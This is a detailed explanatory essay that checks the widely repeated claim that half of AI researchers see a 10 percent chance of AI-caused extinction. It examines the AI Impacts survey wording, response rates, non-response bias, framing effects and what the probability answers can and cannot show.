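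The mistake may be small. The long-run outcome question also had a median answer of 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. If the answers to the general extinction question had a similar spread, "nearly half" would have been correct.

The essay also describes the respondents inaccurately. Its figure of over 700 includes everyone who answered any part of the survey, but only a fraction of them saw the control question. AI Impacts chose people because they had published at two conferences, not because they were "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and asked them whether they worked in industry, in academia or elsewhere.

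Weiss-Blatt wanted the *New York Times* and *Time* to print corrections, but she missed a specific error in the *Times* essay, which had paired the median from one extinction question with the wording of the other. Her article quotes both questions without their medians, so her readers can't see the mismatch.

Tegmark may have based his version on the control question and dropped the part about control. Or he may have started from the 48 percent in the long-run outcome question, rounded it to half and narrowed "extremely bad" to extinction. Both of his links lead to the page where AI Impacts reports all its results, so they don't show which question he used.

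The BroBible headline is hard to match to any survey result because it gives no probability. Taken literally, it understates the share of researchers, since anyone who gives an outcome a probability above zero believes it could happen, and about three quarters of respondents did so for the extremely bad outcome. But few readers will take it literally, because "Half of researchers believe AI could cause humans to go extinct" sounds as if half of them expect extinction or at least consider it quite likely. Readers need the missing 10 percent figure to know otherwise.

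The statistic also reached the public through sources other than Harris and Raskin. AI Impacts lists ten notable places that cited the survey, half of them in the *New York Times*. The essay is one of the ten, listed without comment on its wording.

### What Harris left out

The most important words the talk leaves out are "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Both extinction questions cover human extinction and a second outcome, in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own future. Respondents gave a single number for the two together, so it's impossible to tell how much of it was for extinction.

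Suppose a researcher sees a 2 percent chance that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone and an 8 percent chance that it will leave humans alive but permanently powerless. The researcher should then answer 10 percent to the control question. Harris would count this person as seeing a 10 percent chance of human extinction, five times the person's actual estimate. If enough of the people who answered 10 percent were thinking partly of disempowerment, the median for extinction alone would be lower than 10 percent. It can't be higher if respondents understood that the question covered both outcomes.

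The omission matters less than this example might suggest. The word "similarly" restricts the question to losses of power about as lasting and grave as extinction, so a respondent should not have counted a world in which a few technology companies have too much influence. But the question doesn't specify what severe disempowerment would look like, and Weiss-Blatt reasonably complains that the phrase is vague. Some researchers may have pictured machines keeping humans as pets, and others something much milder.

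Others had shortened the question before Harris did. AI Impacts put its result under the heading "Extinction from human failure to control AI". In her blog post, Grace wrote of "human extinction from AI in general" and moved the words about disempowerment to a footnote. Anyone who saw only the headings or the main text would have read roughly the claim that Harris made on stage. The *New York Times* essay had other faults, but it restored the words about disempowerment.

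Harris also called the respondents "AI researchers". His figure refers to half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, received an invitation, replied to it and happened to get the control question. AI Impacts didn't assume that all of them were AI researchers, because one of its last questions was "Are you an AI researcher?" Holt and the essay both made clear that the figure described survey answers, while Tegmark generalized the most, with "all AI researchers". Whether the respondents represent the profession depends on who answered the survey, however the figure is worded.

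### Why the narrower question drew the higher answer

The medians for the two extinction questions are the wrong way round. Any future in which humanity is destroyed because it can't control AI is also a future in which AI destroys humanity. The reverse isn't true. A government could use an AI system that it controls perfectly well to design a plague, and if the plague got out and killed everyone, AI advances would have helped to cause the extinction without any failure of control. In terms of probability:

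P(disaster caused by AI) = P(disaster through failure to control AI) + P(disaster caused by AI in some other way)

The general extinction question covers a failure of control and every other way AI could cause extinction, so its correct answer can't be lower than the correct answer to the control question. A researcher who gives 10 percent to a failure of control and 3 percent to everything else should answer 13 percent to the general question.

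The same holds for a group's median. If every researcher had answered both questions consistently, each person's answer to the general extinction question would have been at least as high as their answer to the control question. When every number in a list stays the same or rises, the median can't fall. So if the true median for the control question was 10 percent, the median for the general extinction question should have been at least 10 percent.

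No respondent contradicted themselves, however, because nobody was asked both questions. When cleaning the data, AI Impacts ignored some logically impossible answers, such as when one person's probability that an event would have happened by a given year fell for later years. It couldn't apply this normal check to answers from two different people.

AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be noise, with the group asked about control happening to be slightly more worried. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how well it fits their picture of such things.

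Grace called the result weird and leaned towards chance as the explanation. She noted that different people had answered the two questions, and that the median was probably close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. Her explanation is plausible because people prefer round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5 to 10 instead of rising gradually. On the long-run outcome question, the median was 5 percent even though 48 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. If a few more in every hundred had done so, the median would have risen above 5 percent and could have reached 10.

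A rough calculation shows that chance could easily produce this difference between the medians. Suppose that exactly half of all the researchers would have answered 10 percent or more to either question. In a random group of about 150 people, roughly the number who answered each question, that share would typically be off by about four percentage points. It might be 48 percent in one group and 52 in the other. If the next answers below 10 were all 5s, the first group's median would be 5 and the second's would be 10, even though the two groups had almost the same opinions.

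Under the representativeness heuristic, by contrast, a detailed description can seem more probable than a vague one because it is easier to picture, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely such a break was together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability. As in the 2022 survey, each person saw only one version.

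"Future AI advances causing human extinction" is about as vague as the break in relations on its own, because it leaves out what would go wrong. The control question includes a story, one familiar from a century of novels and films about machines escaping their makers' control. A researcher who could think of no particular way for AI "advances" to kill everyone might find that version easier to believe.

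There is good evidence that question wording affected these respondents' answers elsewhere in the survey. Grace reports that when her team asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 29 years. When the team instead asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 46 years, a difference of 17 years between two versions of the same question. If wording can shift researchers' forecasts about their own field that much, it would not be surprising if mentioning a loss of control raised their estimates of extinction risk by a few percentage points.

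People may also have misread the control question because its grammar is awkward, a possibility AI Impacts doesn't discuss. The question asks for the probability of "human inability to control" AI "causing" a disaster. A hurried reader could take the inability for granted and estimate only how likely it would be to end in disaster, which can be much higher. For example, someone who sees a 20 percent chance that humans will lose control of AI, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10 percent but would answer 50 percent on the mistaken reading.

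The mention of disempowerment makes the question even harder. Humans who can't control the most powerful systems on Earth have arguably already lost much of their power, so some respondents may have essentially given the probability that humans will lose control.

Chance is enough to explain the 2022 gap, without any theory about how researchers think. Other explanations remain possible, and the wording may well have contributed. Surveying larger groups would help separate these explanations, because a gap caused by wording should reappear with the same question producing the higher figure, while one caused by chance should shrink or reverse about as often as it returns.

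Harris quoted the highest of the three medians. He may have had a good reason, because the control question is closest to the worries he had heard from people in the industry, or he may have picked the most striking number. Grace summed up the two extinction questions as "5-10%". If Harris had used the general extinction question, he could only have told his audience that half of the respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of disaster.

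## Checking who answered, and whether they represent AI researchers

Harris's "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people, half of the 162 who answered the control question. AI Impacts showed that question to only some of the respondents, so about 12 or 13 percent is a fairer response rate than the 4 percent one critic gave, which counted people who never saw the question as not answering it.

That is still low. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they could be a third of the field but half of the respondents. Based on the evidence, a bias that large is possible but not likely. However, much of that evidence comes from the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts ran more carefully.

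### From 4,271 invitations to 81 answers

AI Impacts published the invitation and response totals in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, gives the counts for individual questions. The last count in the table comes from a critic, and the percentages are calculated from the counts.

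| Group | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to the survey | about 4,271 | 100% |
| Answered at least part of it | 738 | 17.3% |
| Answered the long-run outcome question | 559 | 13.1% |
| Finished the survey | 536 | 12.5% |
| Answered the control question | 162 | 3.8% |
| Answered the general extinction question | 149 | 3.5% |
| Answered 10 percent or more to the control question | 81 | 1.9% |

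The figure of 81 is exactly half of 162, so someone may have worked it out from the median instead of counting answers. It is probably slightly too low. The median of 162 answers, ranked from lowest to highest, is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. If only 81 people had said 10 percent or more, the 81st answer would be below 10 percent. If it were 5 percent and the next were 10 percent, for example, the median would be 7.5 percent. For the median to be 10 percent, at least 82 people must have said 10 percent or more, unless AI Impacts rounded its result or nobody near the middle chose 10 percent. One more person doesn't affect the dispute, though the correction favours Harris.

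### The fact-checks of spring 2023

Melanie Mitchell, who had corrected Senator Murphy's tweet about chemistry, checked the 10 percent claim in a post titled "Do half of AI researchers believe..." and was not convinced by the survey. According to Techdirt, she observed that only 81 people had given a probability of 10 percent or higher. Weiss-Blatt added that some of the 81 were students, and that it was "quite a stretch" to present them as half of a profession with hundreds of thousands of members.

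Mathias Sundin published a second fact-check on 9 May 2023 at Warp News, a website for optimistic technology news. Upcarta, which collects links, lists it under the title *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Sundin called the claim a factoid, meaning an invented or assumed statement that people present as fact. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day.

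Of the 4,271 people invited, 162 answered the control question. That is 3.8 percent, which matches Sundin's response rate of 4 percent. The Daily Beast's 3 percent seems to come from a different question. The Daily Beast reported about 150 answers, which fits the 149 for the general extinction question, or just under 3.5 percent of those invited. If so, it criticised Harris using the count for a question he had not quoted.

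### How many people saw the question

Sundin's calculation counts people who were never shown the question, so it would understate the response rate even for a perfect survey. Suppose all 4,271 researchers had taken part, and AI Impacts had shown the control question to a random fifth of them. His method would give a response rate of 20 percent even if everyone who saw the question had answered it.

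Some readers had assumed that respondents skipped the questions on extinction. In an FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, Grace replied that her team had sent most questions to only a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. She said that on average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 90 percent answered even the most skipped one. These figures are for 2023, and AI Impacts says only that its other surveys were "very similar".

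The 2022 questionnaire supports her main point. AI Impacts numbered the steps of the survey from 1 to 7, but three different blocks of questions are labeled "1 of 7", three are labeled "4 of 7", and both blocks on AI safety are labeled "6 of 7", so nobody was meant to answer them all. The exported file prints the two extinction questions one after the other, so a reader could easily think that every respondent saw both.

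The counts fit this arrangement. One of the two safety blocks was about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. According to Grace and colleagues, 263 people answered it in 2022, about half of the 536 who finished the survey. To someone who didn't know about the split, it would look as if the other half had refused to answer.

Grace and colleagues also write that over 90 percent of the people who saw each question answered it. They say this after giving figures for both years, but their detailed breakdown covers only 2023. If the 90 percent figure also holds for 2022, at most 180 people saw the control question, since 162 answered it. By the same calculation, at most 165 saw the general extinction question, so at least 191 people would have finished the survey without seeing either.

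Part of Grace's reply doesn't apply to the 2022 survey that Harris quoted. She writes that everyone who completed the survey answered two kinds of question about outcomes like extinction. This was true in 2023, when each respondent got the long-run outcome question and one of three extinction questions. In 2022, AI Impacts gave an extinction question only to "a subset of participants".

### The people who dropped out

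Grace also answers "No" when asking whether many people dropped out partway. She is again right about 2023, when 95 percent of respondents finished. But in the 2022 survey, the source of the 10 percent claim, only 73 percent finished, according to Grace and colleagues, and the extinction questions came near the end.

The response rate for the control question is nearer 12 or 13 percent than the 17 percent for the survey as a whole, because only 536 people, or 12.5 percent of those invited, finished. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the control question, except among people returning from earlier surveys, so those who saw it should resemble the others who reached that point in the survey.

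The long-run outcome question was the only block in the third step, so everyone still taking part should have seen it. It got 559 answers, and 536 people finished the survey. Of the 202 people who dropped out, about 180 had probably left by that point and only about two dozen left later, so the two extinction questions can't have driven many people away.

The early questions might have led skeptical researchers to quit the survey. In the first three steps, AI Impacts asked when machines would outdo humans at every task, whether technological progress would then speed up tenfold, and what would happen to humanity. A researcher who found all this far-fetched had good reason to quit, and would probably have given a low probability of extinction. But people also abandon surveys because they are bored or interrupted.

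For the 2023 survey, Grace tested how much drop-outs could have changed the results. She assumed that the least concerned 5 percent had left early and that the least concerned 5 percent of the remainder had skipped the extinction question. The medians she checked stayed at 5 percent. A similar test changes the 2022 result much more. Harris's half would shrink to 36 percent of those who started if everyone who left early would have answered below 10 percent, and grow to 64 percent if they would all have said 10 percent or more. Both assumptions are extreme, but the drop-outs alone could have changed the figure substantially.

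### What chance and non-response could do

The figures in this part are calculations from the published counts and not results that AI Impacts reported. The simplest one assumes that the 162 people were a random sample of the conference authors. Statisticians usually express the difference that chance can make as a margin covering 95 percent of samples:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.077

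One 0.5 is the share who answered 10 percent or more, and the other is the share who answered less. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 42 and 58 percent.

The size of the profession hardly affects this margin. A random sample of 162 is about as accurate for 400,000 people as for 4,000, which is why pollsters can survey a whole country with a thousand interviews. Weiss-Blatt contrasts 81 people with hundreds of thousands, but a small sample is a minor problem if it is random.

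These people chose to reply, so they may differ from the researchers who didn't. Suppose the 162 fairly represent all 738 respondents, and nothing is known about the non-respondents. Half of the 17.3 percent who responded is about 9 percent of those invited. The true share of invited researchers who would say 10 percent or more could then be anywhere from 9 percent, if every non-respondent would have answered below 10 percent, to 91 percent, if none would have. Counting only the people who finished the survey widens the range to between 6 and 94 percent.

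Neither extreme is realistic, so it is more useful to calculate how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose that only a third of the 4,271 researchers, or 1,424 people, would have said 10 percent or more. For them to make up half of the 738 respondents, 369 of them must have replied, a rate of 26 percent. The other 369 replies must have come from the remaining 2,847 researchers, a rate of 13 percent. The concerned researchers would have had to be twice as likely to respond as the others. The table repeats the calculation for other true shares.

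| True share who would say 10 percent or more | Response rate among them | Response rate among the rest | Bias needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| 33% | 26% | 13% | 2 times |
| 25% | 35% | 12% | 3 times |
| 10% | 86% | 10% | 9 times |

The last row is hardly credible because it would require 86 percent of the worried researchers to have answered an email that didn't mention their worry. Even if everyone who dropped out was unconcerned, the required share would still be 63 percent. The 2022 survey is strong evidence that people who saw a 10 percent chance of disaster were more than a small fringe at these conferences, but much weaker evidence that they were half.

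### Evidence on the people who did not reply

A twofold bias is plausible, because some groups of researchers are much more likely to answer such a survey than others. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of respondents and non-respondents, nearly a thousand people in all. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common.

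These differences distort the result only if the groups also hold different opinions. Most of the characteristics showed no statistically significant link with what people expected from HLMI. Women were less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall figure much. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says that respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made researchers look less worried than they were.

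Worry about AI is a different kind of characteristic because it could itself lead someone to answer, but only if they know what the survey is about. The 2022 welcome page, as AI Impacts preserved it, describes "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention risk or extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress. A sceptic who ignored either message was probably ignoring yet another survey rather than protesting against talk of extinction.

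Some people will have recognised the organisers, however. Grace's name and her AI Impacts email address are on the 2022 welcome page. For that survey, she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about AI. Before any reminders, 8 or 9 percent of people responded, whichever logo they saw. Response rates varied more by affiliation. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low when Grace added Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. She attributes this variation to noise.

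This is rare evidence from 2022 itself, but Grace admits it wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. A logo could also change who responds without much effect on the response rate, for example by attracting ten worried researchers and putting off ten sceptics. Ruling that out would require comparing the answers people gave under each logo.

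Paying respondents can also reduce bias by giving people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to one small trial group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The welcome page for the 2022 survey, the one Harris quoted, mentions no payment, so it is harder to argue that payment reduced bias in that survey.

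Grace's best evidence comes from her team's question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. In 2023 only 10.3 percent said "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people whose job is AI safety. If the share was the same in 2022, and all of these people said 10 percent or more, leaving them out would lower Harris's figure from half to 44 percent.

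She also looked at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a question are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because they feel strongly about it. So AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the 5 percent median by responding in large numbers.

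But this result supports a median of 5 percent, and Harris's claim needed a median of 10. It also combines answers to all the 2023 extinction questions, so it doesn't show what people with little prior interest thought about a failure of control in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If such people were more likely to respond in 2022, they could have raised the share answering 10 percent or more without changing a 5 percent median. In 2022, AI Impacts asked the same question about prior thought and published the anonymised answers, so anyone can repeat the test. But splitting 162 people would leave few in each group.

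The opposite worry is that sceptics chose not to respond, and at least one did so in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would one day exist. The vague invitation didn't prevent this, because he could open the survey before deciding.

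It is hard to say how common such refusals are. In the 2024 survey, Grace gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Based on these few replies, the AI Impacts FAQ suggests that principled refusals might make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though Grace doubts it is that many. If 10 percent of non-respondents in 2022 had refused on principle and would all have answered below 10 percent, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true share answering 10 percent or more would be 46 percent instead of 50.

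The true share among researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 was therefore probably closer to half than to a third. The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows what the people who dropped out of the survey early thought. Grace's reply about them describes a different survey.

The surveys had response rates of 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26 percent, but add that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people should expect about 10 percent. That lower figure is a better benchmark for the 2023 survey than for the 2022 one, which went to far fewer people. Even a typical response rate doesn't show that a survey is unbiased, since many surveys may be biased in the same way.

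### Conferences and seniority

Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey behind Harris's statistic would have covered only authors at two conferences. AI Impacts added four more venues for its 2023 survey, but Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that it still left out conferences on ethics and AI, such as FAccT, which deals with fairness, accountability and transparency. She is not related to Melanie Mitchell, who checked the 10 percent claim.

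Her complaint applies even more to the 2022 survey, which sampled from only two venues, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added four venues and found that respondents from the new and original venues held similar opinions. This suggests that the 2022 result wasn't peculiar to the original two. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so we can learn little from the comparison about the views of people who study AI's effects on society, many of whom think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

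The speakers wanted to quote the people who build the technology, as their comparison with aircraft engineers shows, and authors at NeurIPS and ICML are a reasonable choice for that. They are too narrow a group to represent AI researchers in general. AI Impacts chose randomly among authors at those two conferences, so it could not have invited the many people who do applied research in companies without publishing at either one.

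Margaret Mitchell also suspected that the survey attracted junior people, because senior ones have too much email. She hadn't taken part herself because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Grace and colleagues did find that researchers with at least 1,000 citations, a rough sign of seniority, were only 69 percent as likely to respond as researchers overall. But they also found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome, so a survey with more senior researchers would probably have produced much the same number in 2023.

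Weiss-Blatt was bothered that the respondents included students, but whether students count as AI researchers is partly a matter of definition. Graduate students write much of the research presented at NeurIPS and ICML, and a student author is an AI researcher in the ordinary sense. But a listener who heard Harris compare the respondents to the engineers who built a plane would probably not have pictured a student.

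### Funding

Some critics distrust the survey because of who paid for it. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. The article is about the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the project that covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also thanks the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, for encouraging the 2022 survey. The fund was expected to pay for it too, but the exchange went bankrupt.

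Weiss-Blatt is right that these organisations had an interest in the result, but there are few ways that interest could have affected who answered. The invitations went to a random half of the conference authors, so neither Grace nor her funders chose who received one. They had more freedom over what to ask and which results to emphasise, and Dietterich's criticism carries more weight there.

Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but pointed out that she had also written one of the best pieces on arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that a lot of the money went to respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing bias in order to owe someone a biased result. This is a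 sensible answer for 2023, when her team sent $50 to some 2,000 people, but it applies to 2022 only if the team paid respondents then too.

Techdirt linked the funding to another complaint, that the survey lacked serious statistical analysis and that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The criticism of the analysis was fair in 2023, because AI Impacts had reported the results on a web page that gave medians for the two extinction questions without saying how many people had answered them. The criticism about peer review was weaker even then, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the nearly identical 2016 survey in 2018. The same journal published the paper covering the 2022 results in October 2025. Peer review doesn't remove non-response bias, but it did get the awkward figure of 73 percent published.

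## Working out what a 10 percent answer means

Even if the people who answered the control question represented their field perfectly and typed exactly what they thought, a listener would still need to know what they had estimated. Their answers cover outcomes besides extinction and give no date, and most people have had no practice at putting a percentage on such an event.

An answer of 10 percent is good evidence that a researcher takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence that the danger is 10 percent rather than 2 or 30. The airplane comparison still works if the figure is fairly imprecise, but it implies that the researchers had a kind of knowledge that nobody had in 2022.

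### Extinction and disempowerment together

Grace lists the unclear outcome among the most serious weaknesses of her surveys. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she says her team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. She sees some evidence that literal extinction made up only a small part of people's answers. Several respondents wrote about risks other than extinction when they had room to comment, and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things.

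Her defence is that the difference doesn't matter for many purposes. A government deciding whether to pay for AI safety research has a reason to do so in either case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes the two by their consequences. Extinction leaves no humans alive, while a permanent loss of agency removes the capacities people need to shape their future.

But Grace warns that shortening both to "risk of extinction" can mislead people, perhaps more than they would expect, because "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. Someone who hears "extinction" might picture an engineered plague and want stricter rules for biology laboratories. Someone who hears "disempowerment" might picture governments and companies irreversibly handing decisions to machines, which laboratory rules would not prevent. Harris said "extinct" and then compared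 it to a plane crash that kills everyone on board.

### No date and no description of the machine

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He also found it unclear what the imagined AI would be able to do, and when. He thought such vague ideas were dangerous because they distracted from more urgent problems.

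His objection also applies to the 2022 control question, since AI Impacts used the same wording in both years. Grace replied that knowing whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern was important and deserved at least one survey, though not at the expense of everything else. This reply addresses the complaint about distraction better than the one about vagueness.

A better answer to part of the complaint is that a question about a total risk doesn't have to name a mechanism. A doctor can estimate a patient's chance of dying within ten years without naming the cause, and the estimate for heart attacks alone would be lower. But the doctor does need a time limit, because the patient's chance of dying eventually is 100 percent.

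The effect of a missing date is easy to calculate. If a disaster has the same probability p in every year, the chance that it happens at some point in n years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year gives a total risk of about 10 percent over 105 years and 63 percent over 1,000 years. Two researchers who agreed about the yearly risk could still give these two answers if one was thinking of the next century and the other of the next millennium. The yearly risk from AI is unlikely to stay constant, but the total would still depend on the period each researcher had in mind.

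A project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, suggests that people with very different views about this century can have similar views about the distant future. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). (This is Keiran Harris, the podcast's producer, not the speaker in "The A.I. Dilemma".) The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. Over the next 1,000 years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent.

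The longer period doesn't explain all of this, because the second question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. But Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about timing. A sceptic from this project could have answered the undated control question with 10 percent or more while thinking that the risk before 2100 was very small.

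In 2023, AI Impacts added a version of the general extinction question with a 100-year time limit. The median answer was 5 percent, the same as without the limit. Perhaps most respondents had been thinking of roughly the next century anyway, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. The control question, which Harris quoted, has no version with a time limit.

Describing the AI in the question would also help, though maybe less than van Erven hoped. The 22 participants got a fairly exact definition of powerful AI, as systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics put the chance that such systems would exist by 2100 at 90 percent, and the worried group put it at 88 percent. Karger still suspected the two groups pictured different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a single extinction probability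 as informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. The control question specifies one assumption, that humans fail to control the AI, but leaves the rest to the respondent.

### Whether 10 percent means 10 percent

People prefer round numbers, so some of the respondents Harris counted as answering "10% or greater" may have had 8 percent in mind. The error is small, and rounding in the other direction would offset some of it.

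A much larger error is possible if people who type small percentages mean something closer to one in a million. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that Karger and his colleagues described in a 2023 report. The experiment was added to a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

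For comparison, the researchers asked similar questions of 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. The graduates first answered in percentages. The researchers then went back and showed them ten events with their probabilities, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, participants answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

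| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

This framing effect is far larger than the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking about HLMI. But participants both saw the examples and switched from percentages to odds, so the medians don't show which change mattered more.

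Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a follow-up in which his team removed the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number left. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have just wanted to say that the risk was as low as it could be. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" was not a literal estimate, and the original 2 percent may not have been one either.

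People also use large numbers this way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. Asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she replied, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She apparently meant this figure, which is higher than the survey's median, to show that she wasn't very worried.

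Grace takes the experiment seriously but doubts that it undermines her survey. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, but who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. It is hard to see why that person would type 5. She also points to the many answers above the median. If respondents who typed 5 meant less than 1 percent, it is unclear what those who typed 50 meant.

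The medians in Karger's results can't settle the first argument, even though the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to almost nothing. Suppose 101 people take part, and 51 of them give AI-caused extinction 2 percent or less. If only those 51 switch to 1 in 30 million or lower, the median can fall from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, although everyone who said 3 percent or more has kept the same answer.

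The same reasoning applies to Harris's statistic. Even if everyone who answered below 10 percent really meant one in a million, half of the respondents would still have answered 10 percent or more. The statistic would be misleading only if people who answered 10 percent or higher also meant a tiny probability. Someone would have to compare each AI researcher's two answers to find out. Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters.

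Grace is also doubtful because the effect is extreme and, as far as she knows, only this one experiment has found it. She would also expect people who think harder about AI to come across other rare events and lower their estimates, yet the estimates of respondents who had thought a lot about AI were similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. This argument is weaker than the others, because worry may have led those people to think about AI so much.

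Even if other researchers repeated the result, the lower numbers would not necessarily be more accurate. Karger demonstrated this with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that a person in the United States had less than a one in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the true figure he gave of around 1 in 50,000. Karger expected examples to improve forecasts of rare events generally, but he was still testing this. Such tests use risks with known rates, and there is no known rate for extinction by AI.

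A probability of 1 in 30 million also requires extraordinary confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small risk estimate is suspect if the argument behind it has a larger chance of being wrong. Their test case was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where physicists had calculated tiny probabilities of disaster. The arithmetic is simple:

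P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure of an argument that AI can't cause extinction, and would put the risk at 1 percent if the argument failed. Their overall estimate should then be 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times higher than 1 in 30 million. Few members of the public can have had an argument that good. But this doesn't justify an answer of 10 percent. The range between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 is huge, and the survey question gives respondents little help in choosing a figure within it.

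### How far the researchers' expertise goes

Dietterich, who read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, told Scientific American that he didn't think most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis. Respondents to the 2022 version can hardly have done one, since they had about 15 minutes for a survey that also asked about laundry and poker. Dietterich wanted money to go instead to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

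A researcher's training also covers only part of the question. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that companies will ever build AI powerful enough to be dangerous at 50 percent, the chance that humans then fail to control it at 50 percent, and the chance that this failure ends in extinction or something similar at 40 percent. Multiplying these gives 10 percent. An AI researcher knows more than most people about the first two, but the third depends on how governments react, how fragile food supplies and power grids are, and how easily a disease can spread. If the researcher changed only the third estimate, from 40 percent to 1 percent, the answer would fall to 0.25 percent.

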